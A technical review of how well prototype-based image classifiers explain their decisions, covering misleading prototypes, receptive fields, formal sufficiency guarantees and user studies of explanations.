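Hoffmann and colleagues showed that similarity in a model's latent space can differ from the similarity people see. The model can match a stomach to a head, and it can give two nearly identical photographs different best matches. The car experiment also showed that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are relevant to the task, so a developer who reports 85 per cent accuracy alongside a gallery of prototypes has not shown that those prototypes are relevant.

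Neither study shows that prototypes are usually meaningless when nobody has interfered with them. The noise came from a search for failures, the compression was a planted shortcut, and the car patches came from a dataset that no developer of a bird classifier would use. Hoffmann and colleagues say explicitly that they don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. Baniecki and Biecek call prototype networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", but their results support only the narrower claim that the design alone doesn't make the prototypes interpretable.

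### Finding out what a prototype responds to

In *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues examined such prototypes in a ProtoPNet that classified birds with 78.3 per cent accuracy. They altered one characteristic of a photograph at a time by shifting its hue, reducing its saturation or contrast, warping its shapes or smoothing its texture. They measured each characteristic's importance by how much the alteration reduced the prototype's similarity to the same position in the photograph. To make the characteristics comparable, they set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the training photographs equally far in latent space on average.

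A prototype's overall score for one characteristic averages this fall over the training photographs:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k-\hat g_k)}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Here *g<sub>k</sub>* is the similarity to photograph *k* and *ĝ<sub>k</sub>* is the similarity after the alteration. The weighting matters because most photographs don't contain the part in question. Suppose shifting the hue lowers the similarity from 4 to 1 in a photograph that shows the part and from 0.5 to 0.4 in one that doesn't. The plain average of the two falls is 1.55, but the weighted average is 2.68, much closer to the fall of 3 in the photograph that shows the part.

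For many of the prototypes the researchers display, the scores agreed with what a person would guess. For instance, a yellow patch depended on hue. This is some evidence that ordinary prototypes often mean roughly what they appear to mean, although the researchers judged the agreement by eye and didn't count how often it occurred.

Other prototypes were misleading. One showed webbed feet, but hue mattered far more than shape, and its best matches among other species had red feet. Another showed a red eye, but hue had little influence. Its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye, and in at least one of them the eye was black. Someone judging only by how these two prototypes looked would expect the wrong birds to match.

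The method adds the reason for a match, which ProtoPNet's explanation leaves out, but it covers only the properties that someone thinks to alter. A developer who suspected compression could add it, but the original five alterations don't isolate it. The properties also overlap, since smoothing a texture can blur the outline of a shape. There is also no known correct answer to compare the scores with.

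One of the checks is also doubtful. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues report that the scores didn't differ significantly between training and test photographs, but they cite extremely small *p*-values. With the test they name, such small values would normally indicate a difference.

Some prototypes have no single meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes PIP-Net prototypes that combine throats and heads of different colours, and proposes adjusting them with user feedback. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead chooses prototypes that look more like the input. Across five datasets, its matches were on average 17 per cent closer than those of the best earlier model on two automatic measures of visual similarity. These measures are a proxy for human judgement, which the study didn't collect. Closer matches should make explanations less puzzling, but when two patches look alike in every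 respect, even more properties could be the one that mattered to the classifier.

### Showing several patches for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which addresses this ambiguity by illustrating each prototype with several patches. If all the patches are blue but show different parts of a bird, the prototype probably stands for the colour.

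ProtoPNet compares the input with one stored vector, so displaying the nearest few patches would be slightly misleading. ProtoConcepts therefore turns the prototype into a ball in latent space, with a centre and a radius. It gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity, so any training patch there illustrates the prototype equally well. Suppose the edge of a ball lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from its centre. Patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 would have similarities of 2.40 and 1.25 in ProtoPNet. In ProtoConcepts, both have the similarity of a patch at the edge, 1.10.

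Training pulls several prototypes towards each photograph to fill the balls, and penalises large radii to keep the balls from covering unrelated things. The initial radius has to be chosen carefully. In one version, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes with any training patches inside them, and accuracy fell to 81.5 per cent after the empty ones were removed. A starting radius of 4.5 left 188 usable prototypes and gave an accuracy of 85.2 per cent. Accuracy was otherwise close to the original models'. With VGG-19, for example, ProtoPNet reached 78.0 per cent and the version with balls reached 77.9.

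Ma and colleagues give the example of a male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet matched its throat to a single patch with a red throat, which suggests that red was the evidence. But the corresponding ball also contained patches with grey throats, so the prototype seemed to represent the grey head and its transition to a white breast, whether or not the throat was red.

They also tested whether the extra patches help people. Online participants saw the explanations for a model's two most likely species and were asked which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet; guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable, but the test used only ten photographs.

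Showing several patches narrows down the meaning only if people can see what the patches have in common. In the JPEG experiment, a ball might contain only compressed patches, but a person would look for a trait the birds shared. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the viewer still has to infer the meaning. They didn't test whether the balls resist designed noise.

### Giving the concepts names

Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models where security matters. These models first predict attributes that people have named and labelled, such as "yellow crown", and then compute the class from those attributes. They have no stored patches that anyone could swap for images of cars, and a person can compare each named attribute with the photograph. Baniecki and Biecek note that nobody had yet studied backdoors in these models.

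A label defines what a concept should mean, but the network may predict the concept from something else. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38,400 artificial images of birds, each showing a bird with one attribute changed. People checked samples of the images to confirm that the change was visible and the species still recognisable. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, one concept bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown, and its full list of predicted attributes matched the standard list for a blue jay.

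Several other models also failed to detect the changed attributes reliably. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species they predict. This works on the training data because blue jays in real photographs have blue crowns, so a network that recognises the species by any means can fill in the rest of the attributes correctly. The explanation "it is a blue jay because its crown is blue" is then backwards, because the model inferred the blue crown from the species.

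*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines named concepts with prototypes to make such errors easier to find. The model divides an image into parts, matches each part to a prototype and copies the concepts attached to that prototype. A table shows a picture of every prototype next to its concepts. If a picture of a 1 carries the label "5", a person can correct the label or delete the prototype, and the change applies to every later prediction.

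When the model was trained on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong labels, correcting the faulty prototypes raised its concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent, and deleting them raised it from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent. On CUB-200, the model predicted concepts about as accurately as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, at 90.0 against 89.9 per cent.

Readers can use the table to check the link between a prototype and its name. The link between a new image and the prototype still depends on closeness in latent space, where the model could confuse the head with the stomach. Colamonaco and colleagues reduce this risk by hiding the rest of the image when the model examines a part, so the background can't influence the match. For the birds, however, they treated each photograph as a single part, so readers can't tell from a match whether the crown, the wing or the branch behind the bird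 produced it.

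## Whether the highlighted patch and the listed prototypes account for the decision

Even when a prototype has a clear meaning, ProtoPNet's explanation can leave out part of what produced the decision. The box on the photograph may exclude pixels that affected the match, and the few prototypes shown may not be enough to determine the class. Both problems can occur even though the similarities in the explanation are the ones the network computed.

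### Why the box can be in the wrong place

ProtoPNet draws the box by enlarging its 7 by 7 similarity map as if each cell summarised only the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it, but each cell depends on a much larger region, called its receptive field. This region grows with each convolution, because every layer combines each position in the previous layer's output with its neighbours. Each time the network shrinks the grid, later layers reach twice as far. In VGG-16, the central cell of the final grid depends on 212 by 212 pixels, about 90 per cent of the photograph.

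Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues calculated the exact receptive fields in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023). For VGG-16, a cell's receptive field covered 52.5 per cent of the image on average. Cells near the border lower this average because part of their field lies outside the photograph. For most of the networks previously used with part prototypes, the average was 100 per cent, although the box marks only the top 5 per cent of pixels.

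The position of the box is also an assumption. Swapping the rows and columns of the latent grid would move the box to another part of the photograph but leave every class score the same, because the scores depend only on the highest similarities.

Carmichael and colleagues' own classifier, PixPNet, takes its latent features from an earlier layer and displays the actual receptive field. On uncropped bird photographs, its accuracy was 75.3 per cent when the field averaged 9.7 per cent of the image, 79.8 per cent when it averaged 52.5 per cent, and 80.1 per cent when it averaged 70.4 per cent. Limiting the field to roughly the size of a bird's head therefore lowered accuracy by about five points. *ProtoMask* (2025) instead limits the field by using segmentation masks to cut the image into pieces, which the network processes separately.

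### Changing the pixels outside the box

A receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a similarity score, but some of those pixels may have almost no influence. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside a prototype's highlighted box can affect its score. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10 per cent of its enlarged map. They then searched for noise that would lower this similarity as far as possible, changing only pixels outside the box. The search otherwise resembled the one that moved a match from a bird's head to its stomach. If the box contained all the evidence, the similarity would not change.

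The benchmark reports four measures:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, divided by the area they cover together. For example, a box 70 pixels wide that shifts sideways by 10 pixels has a location change of 25 per cent.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
- Rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it.
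- Accuracy change is the difference in accuracy before and after the noise.

The table shows results on CUB-200 with ResNet-34. TesNet compares the directions of feature vectors instead of their distances, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
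| ProtoPNet, corrected | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, corrected | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, corrected | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, corrected | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |

TesNet's activation changes little partly because of the scale on which it measures similarity. If noise doubles the squared distance between a patch and a prototype from 0.02 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 3.93 to 3.26, or 17 per cent. For vectors of length 1, the same change lowers cosine similarity only from 0.99 to 0.98. Sacha and colleagues also attribute TesNet's robustness to its similarity function, because training it without its special losses made little difference. TesNet's accuracy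 still fell by 5.8 points, not much less than ProtoPNet's 8.2.

The correction has two parts. The first passes each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This lengthens training by about 40 per cent. The second covers random rectangles in half the training images with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the activation change to 5.0 per cent, and accuracy was 78.6 per cent before the noise and 77.0 per cent after it. Adding the penalty made the matches more local but lowered accuracy by two to three points.

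These figures can be too low or too high. The search may miss the most damaging noise, so a low figure doesn't prove that a match is local. If the box cuts off the tip of a beak, the tip counts as outside evidence and can raise the figure, even though the explanation isn't misleading.

### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and replaces the enlarged map with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which applies LRP to the similarity of one prototype instead of a class score. PRP first assigns the whole similarity to the grid position where the prototype matched best, then divides it among the channels in inverse proportion to the squared difference between patch and prototype in each channel. If the similarity is 3 and two channels have squared differences of 0.1 and 0.3, they receive 2.25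 and 0.75. LRP then continues down to the pixels in the usual way. One possible weakness is that a feature missing from both the patch and the prototype also matches closely, so it can receive a large share.

To test whether the enlarged maps reveal a shortcut, Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on traffic signs and put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training data. In testing, the network recognised every stop sign with a square but only 6.5 per cent of those without one. On the enlarged maps, just two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to touch the square. Removing these two did not eliminate the shortcut. Accuracy on marked signs fell to 21.6 per cent, but after the researchers refitted the last layer it rose again to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. The other eight prototypes must have carried information about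 the square too.

In a second version, only half of the training signs had the square. The PRP maps for this network showed relevance on the square for all ten prototypes, though to different degrees. Removing the two prototypes that looked suspicious on the enlarged maps left accuracy on marked signs at 100 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the network also recognised 94.6 per cent of clean stop signs and so had other ways to identify the marked ones.

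Since they couldn't isolate the shortcut in a few prototypes, Gautam and colleagues removed the affected training images. To find these images, they treated each image's ten PRP maps as ten views and applied clustering methods designed for multi-view data. With squares on half of the signs, the best method separated marked from clean images perfectly, whereas SpRAy on ordinary LRP heatmaps sorted 64.7 per cent correctly. When they put squares on 15 per cent of the stop signs and labelled those as speed limits, SpRAy reached 97.6 per cent, close to the best method's 99.4.

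### Sanity checks of the highlighted patches

Enlarged maps hid a shortcut in the stop sign example, but they can also suggest one that doesn't exist, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They compared enlarged maps with PRP, random maps and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. They multiplied the SmoothGrad result by the pixel values.

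They ran two checks on test photographs from CUB-200. The first was a deletion test that blackened up to 2 per cent of the pixels and measured how much of the prototype's similarity remained on average, so lower values are better. The second counted patches that seemed to show only background, meaning less than 5 per cent of the patch overlapped the bird. The table gives both results.

| Model | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random map |
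|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 0.74; 23.3% | 0.70; 16.6% | 0.68; 19.9% | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 0.71; 8.8% | 0.61; 8.0% | 0.66; 6.1% | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 0.95; 51.9% | 0.65; 0.5% | 0.82; 14.5% | 0.98 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged maps were barely better than random ones. More than half of its patches appeared to show only background in these maps, compared with almost none when PRP was used. A reader of the enlarged maps might therefore conclude that the tree compared branches rather than birds. The gap was smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

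The first check matters more than the second. A map that always highlighted the bird would never show background, whatever the classifier relied on.

Whether PRP outperforms the enlarged map depends on the network. Carmichael and colleagues ran the reverse test, starting from a random image and restoring the pixels in the order each map ranked them. With a PixPNet built on ResNet-50, PRP scored 0.34, below the enlarged map's 0.42 and the 0.58 of their own receptive-field map. On ResNet-18, PRP scored 0.95, above the enlarged map's 0.88. PixPNet uses a different similarity measure from ProtoPNet, which may partly explain why these results disagree with those of Xu-Darme and colleagues. A developer would have to repeat such a test on their own network before choosing a map.

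Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that a match can depend mostly on a small region even if its receptive field covers the whole image. When they chose the pixels with PRP, blackening less than 2 per cent of a training image removed over 80 per cent of the similarity for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. The same drop took about 7 per cent with VGG-19 or with ProtoTree. So a small box may be reasonable if it is in the right place. However, blackening shows which pixels a match needs and doesn't rule out the influence from elsewhere in the image that Sacha and colleagues measured.

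### Evidence from elsewhere in vision transformers

Because attention mixes information between patches, the features at the position of a wing can also describe the head. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested how much classifiers depend on this mixing by processing each highlighted region without the other patches. On CUB-200, accuracy fell by 40 points for a transformer version of ProtoPNet and by 82 points, to near chance, for ProtoViT.

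Part of this fall in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input, because these networks were trained on whole photographs. But retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only some of it. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part of the bird with a uniform colour, and existing models still assigned that part 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts and processes each one separately. The class score is the exact sum of the terms for each part and for each of the fifteen pairs of parts. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for other models. The parts aren't completely separate, because the method uses the whole photograph to set their boundaries and weights each part by its share of the bird's area.

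### The same top three, two different classes

The second problem arises even if every box is in the right place. Suppose a classifier has two classes with ten prototypes each. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1, and the screen shows the three highest similarities.

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, top three | 2.5 + 2.2 + 1.8 = 6.5 | 2.5 + 2.2 + 1.8 = 6.5 |
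| Class A, other seven together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class A, total | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Class B, ten prototypes | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 |
| Prediction | A | B |

The display shows the same three prototypes for both photographs, but the predictions differ. Many weak matches can outweigh a few strong ones, and the display omits the weak ones. Listing only class B's best matches for the second photograph would also hide the problem, because the viewer wouldn't see that the three strongest matches supported class A.

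*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with penguins. A classifier recognises a royal penguin, and the explanation shows the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. The scores are 115 for "royal penguin" and 47 for "emperor penguin". If the similarity to an emperor's beak rises from 1 to 6 and the similarity to an emperor's neck patch rises from 3 to 7, the emperor's score becomes 137 and the prediction changes, even though the royal beak is still the strongest match.

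### Sets of facts that guarantee the class

Soria and colleagues presented a remedy at the AAAI 2026 conference. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent features such that every image for which those facts hold receives the same class. If *v* is the image, *c* its predicted class, *f* the part of the network that produces the latent features, κ the whole classifier and φ the condition that the facts in the set *E* impose, the definition is

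$$\forall x:\quad \phi_E\big(f(x),f(v)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=c$$

The simplest version lists prototypes from the highest similarity downwards. Each addition lowers the limit on the similarity of the unlisted prototypes, since none of them can exceed the last one listed. The algorithm then computes the worst case for the predicted class, in which that class has the lowest similarities the list allows and every rival has the highest. The list is complete when the predicted class scores higher than every rival even in this worst case.

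For the first photograph above, four prototypes are enough to account for the decision. The top three and one of class B's at 0.6 show that class A scores at least 6.5 and class B at most 6.0. The second photograph needs fourteen, if class A's seven weak prototypes are equally strong. The top three all count against the prediction, class B. Even after all ten of class B's prototypes are listed, the unlisted ones could still add as much as 0.8 each to class A and change the result. The fourteenth, at about 0.07, rules this out because none of the remaining prototypes can be stronger.

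Two other versions use distances between latent patches and prototypes. The first relies on the triangle inequality. If a patch is at distance 0.5 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 3 from a second prototype, the patch must be between 2.5 and 3.5 from the second. Its similarity to the second prototype is then between 0.08 and 0.15, so the explanation does not need to list it.

The other version treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. Suppose two prototypes are 5 apart, and a patch is 3 from the first and 4 from the second. The patch must be where the two spheres meet, so it is within 2.4 of a fixed point on the line between the prototypes. This limits its distance to any third prototype, and each additional known distance can narrow down where the patch could be.

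For both distance versions, the algorithm adds facts until the class is certain, then removes facts until every remaining one is needed for that certainty. A different set of facts might still be smaller. Neither version needs the computationally intensive general-purpose solvers that earlier formal methods relied on.

### How large the sets are

The table shows the average set size for correct and wrong predictions, measured in prototypes for the first version and in patch-prototype pairs for the triangle version. Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each dataset, starting with ten prototypes per class. They tested the triangle version on only five images per class for every dataset except CIFAR-10.

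| Dataset | Prototypes, correct | Prototypes, wrong | Pairs, correct | Pairs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9 | none sampled | 6 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Oxford Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Oxford Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB-200 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

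On CUB-200, the method needed all 98,000 possible pairs of the 49 positions and 2,000 prototypes to explain wrong predictions. The pair counts are high on datasets with larger images because ruling out a strong match generally requires information about every position in the grid.

The original recommendation for ProtoPNet was to show as many prototypes as each class has, usually ten. On average, showing that many guaranteed the predicted class only for MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations for their networks were misleading or too optimistic.

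That conclusion is too strong if "misleading" means that a real photograph with the same top ten would get a different label. The worst case combines the highest similarities for one class with the lowest for another, and perhaps no photograph produces that combination. So although the calculation proves that a long list is sufficient, a shorter one may also be sufficient for real images.

Soria and colleagues suggest using a set's size as a sign of uncertainty, since wrong predictions needed larger sets. They report averages but not how well a size threshold would separate wrong predictions from correct ones. A large set may often reflect a small gap between the two highest class scores, and that gap is much easier to compute.

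The guarantee also covers only the computation from the latent grid onward, not which pixels produced the latent features. Even a complete set can therefore come with boxes in the wrong places.

### Extending the guarantee to other classifiers

These calculations apply to ProtoPNet's straight-line distances. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) adapts them to several other designs. For TesNet, it replaces distances with angles, which also obey a triangle inequality, and spheres with circular caps on the surface of a sphere. For networks whose prototypes are Gaussians with the same spread in every direction, it converts each similarity back to a distance. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the grid from its highest, so the paper calculates limits for both the average and the highest similarity.

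The argument is simpler for PIP-Net, because its prototypes' values at each grid position sum to 1. If one prototype has 0.7, the others can have at most 0.3 between them. Most of PIP-Net's weights are also zero, so another version of the algorithm starts by listing every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class. These prototypes determine that class's score exactly, so the algorithm adds others only to limit the scores of rival classes.

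The table gives the average number of prototypes in the simplest version, which lists them from the highest similarity downwards.

| Classifier | Flowers | Pets | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |

PIP-Net's sets on CUB-200 average 18 prototypes, by far the fewest for birds. The standard deviation is 38, so most sets must be smaller than the average and a few much larger. Starting from the non-zero weights reduced PIP-Net's sets to 30 prototypes on pets and 103 on flowers, but on birds the sets then included 28 per cent of all prototypes, compared with 2.3 per cent when starting from the simple list. No method was best on every dataset. The distance versions for TesNet and the Gaussian network didn't finish within the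 time limit on CUB-200.

The sizes also depend on the particular network. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on CUB-200 here but 239 in the earlier study, counting correct and wrong predictions together. On flowers, it needed 199 here but 288 in the earlier study.

Soria and colleagues prefer to compare classifiers by relative size, which is the size of a set divided by the largest possible size. The version based on PIP-Net's shared total does very well by this measure, at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but on flowers that still leaves a person with 250 pairs to read. Relative size only measures how much the method left out.

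### A guarantee or a list someone can read

A list of three prototypes is easy to read, but it may not determine the predicted class, and a list of 314 that does determine it is too long for a person to check. Soria and colleagues themselves consider explanations with thousands of elements too large for people to use. A computer could still use the long lists, for instance to compare two versions of a classifier or to find prototypes that are not needed for any prediction.

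Changing the classifier can shorten the list itself. PixPNet replaces ProtoPNet's last layer with a plain sum of each class's own similarities. On CUB-200, this reduces the numbers needed to explain one class score from 4,000 (a similarity and a weight for each of 2,000 prototypes) to ten. Those ten numbers give the score exactly, but they don't show why the classifier chose this species over the other 199, because they don't include the other species' scores.

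For a single photograph, a short display could show the strongest patches, how much of the class score they account for, and the runner-up's total, without any formal method. In the example above, the display for the first photograph would show that the strongest patches account for 6.5 of class A's 7.0, against a total of 6.0 for class B. For the second, it would show class B's total of 8.0 against 7.0 for class A, and that class A had the three strongest matches. This would explain the outcome for each photograph, but it wouldn't guarantee that another photograph with the same strongest patches gets the same class.

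## Studies of people who use prototype explanations

A short display of patches is useful only if people reach better conclusions with it than without it, and automatic measures can't establish this. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared three common measures of heatmap quality with how accurately people judged a classifier's predictions when they saw the heatmaps, and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

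### Four kinds of task

User studies set people different tasks, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another. Suppose a classifier mistakes a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher, and its explanation consists of photographs of flycatchers. Researchers could ask participants to

- rate how clear or convincing the photographs are, which measures liking;
- guess which species the classifier chose, which measures how well they can predict the model;
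- judge whether the classifier is right, which measures whether they can spot errors;
- name the species before and after seeing the classifier's answer, which measures whether they decide better.

Clear photographs of flycatchers would make the classifier's choice easy to guess, but they might also persuade people that it was right.

Ma and colleagues tested ProtoConcepts by asking participants to guess the model's choice. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study in which 125 people also guessed a model's choice, using either lists of 8 to 32 concepts or ten example images.

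The user study of ProDG, which creates its prototypes with an image generator, mostly measured how much participants liked the explanations. Borycki and colleagues asked participants how similar the prototypes looked to the photograph and whether they could see the prototypes' features in it. Participants also ranked three methods by how well each seemed to reflect the model's decision. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. But participants couldn't observe how the model decided, so the ranking shows only which explanations looked plausible to them.

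Borycki and colleagues write that ProDG differed significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. They probably reversed the two results, because their test applies one threshold to every pair of methods, and the gap between ProDG and EPIC is the larger one.

In another question, which had correct answers, participants picked the set of prototypes that matched the photograph, where the alternative came from randomly chosen classes. On ImageNet, they were right 73 per cent of the time with ProDG, 59 per cent with InfoDisent and 57 per cent with EPIC. ProDG's pictures therefore contain recognisable information about the photograph, although each question used only three ImageNet photographs. None of the questions asked participants to find the model's mistakes.

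### Accepting a prediction or choosing among four

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with 19 experiments of 50 online participants each, 950 in total. For comparison, the studies included heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions.

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The researchers hid the names of the species so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds. Its last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

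| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet gave the clearest indication of errors, since acceptance was 19.6 points lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The difference was only 3.2 points with ProtoTree.

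Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show that the explanations raised acceptance. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, because the species names were hidden. Some participants may simply have tended to answer "correct".

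The distinction task is also an imperfect measure of how well people spot errors. When the model is right, the correct species is also the model's choice, so participants can score well by picking whichever explanation looks strongest. Participants may have done this with Grad-CAM. When the model was wrong, they found the true species 26.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, but identified the model's choice 53.6 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues did not run this task on wrong predictions for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

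The explanations were also simpler than the real ones, which had overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matching patches but not its similarity scores or weights. With ProtoTree, they chose among the four species by making the last two decisions in the tree themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for hiding the scores and for separating the prototypes by class, because the models classify images by combining all the scores. The criticism seems fair for ProtoPNet, because the patches alone don't show when many weak matches outweigh a few strong ones.

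Participants also rated how similar each pair of matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings were practically unrelated to the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). Hoffmann and colleagues had shown such a mismatch with deliberately altered photographs, but this study found it with ordinary test photographs.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value apparently indicates agreement because the best match has rank 1. Neither was statistically significant (reported *p* = 0.49 and 0.12). However, these *p*-values fit a calculation on only ten points, presumably one for each rank, and a test on so few points can miss even a fairly strong relationship. Elhadri and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a clear misalignment between people and part-prototype models, but only the ProtoTree result supports this well.

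Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was 6.2 per cent higher for low-risk uses, or 10.9 per cent higher for high-risk ones.

### How similar examples can hide or reveal a mistake

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) included a comparison group. In two experiments, 349 people rated the correctness of a digit classifier's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw the three training digits most similar to the input. For instance, a 6 that the classifier had read as a 0 was shown with three 0s that looked like 6s. Others saw three unrelated digits.

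Similar examples raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. This effect is small, and people still clearly recognised the answers as wrong, which isn't surprising, since they could read the digits without help. The examples had no reliable effect on the ratings of correct answers or on trust in the system.

The ratings also depended on how many mistakes people saw. Wrong answers received an average rating of 1.23 when they made up 3 per cent of the examples and 1.99 when they made up 60 per cent. A rating of "correctness" may therefore partly reflect how understandable a mistake seems.

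In the 2021 study mentioned above, Nguyen and colleagues found that similar examples could help people spot errors. They asked 320 non-experts whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the label, its confidence, a definition and three random training images of the predicted class. One group also saw the three images from that class nearest to the input in latent space. A third of the test images contained adversarial noise that had made the classifier mislabel them.

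On ImageNet, participants who saw the nearest images were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent of the time for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4 per cent for those who saw only the confidence. The advantage over Grad-CAM was statistically significant. In one example, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The mistake was visible because even the nearest images of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

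When people judged labels for 120 breeds of dog, seeing the nearest images lowered their accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent. The drop came from images with adversarial noise, for which the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. On unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, the nearest images gave the highest accuracy of all the methods, 82.9 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for a rule that automatically accepted every label above a confidence threshold.

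These results suggest that nearest examples help when the classes look different enough for a person to notice a mismatch. When two classes look alike, the nearest example of the wrong class can closely resemble the input.

### Marking the patches that match

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested whether people do better when they can see which parts of the examples match the input. The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each method on each of two datasets. One of the classifiers, CHM-Corr, finds the 50 training photographs nearest to the input and re-ranks them by their five best pairs of matching patches. It then predicts the most common label among the top 20. Its explanation shows five of these photographs with the matching patches marked, so people see part of how the classifier actually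 made its decision.

For bird images, people who saw no explanation rejected 41.2 per cent of the wrong labels. People shown ordinary nearest neighbours rejected 33.2 per cent, and those shown CHM-Corr's marked patches rejected 53.5 per cent. People shown the marked patches also accepted slightly fewer correct labels than those who saw no explanation, 86.0 compared with 89.9 per cent.

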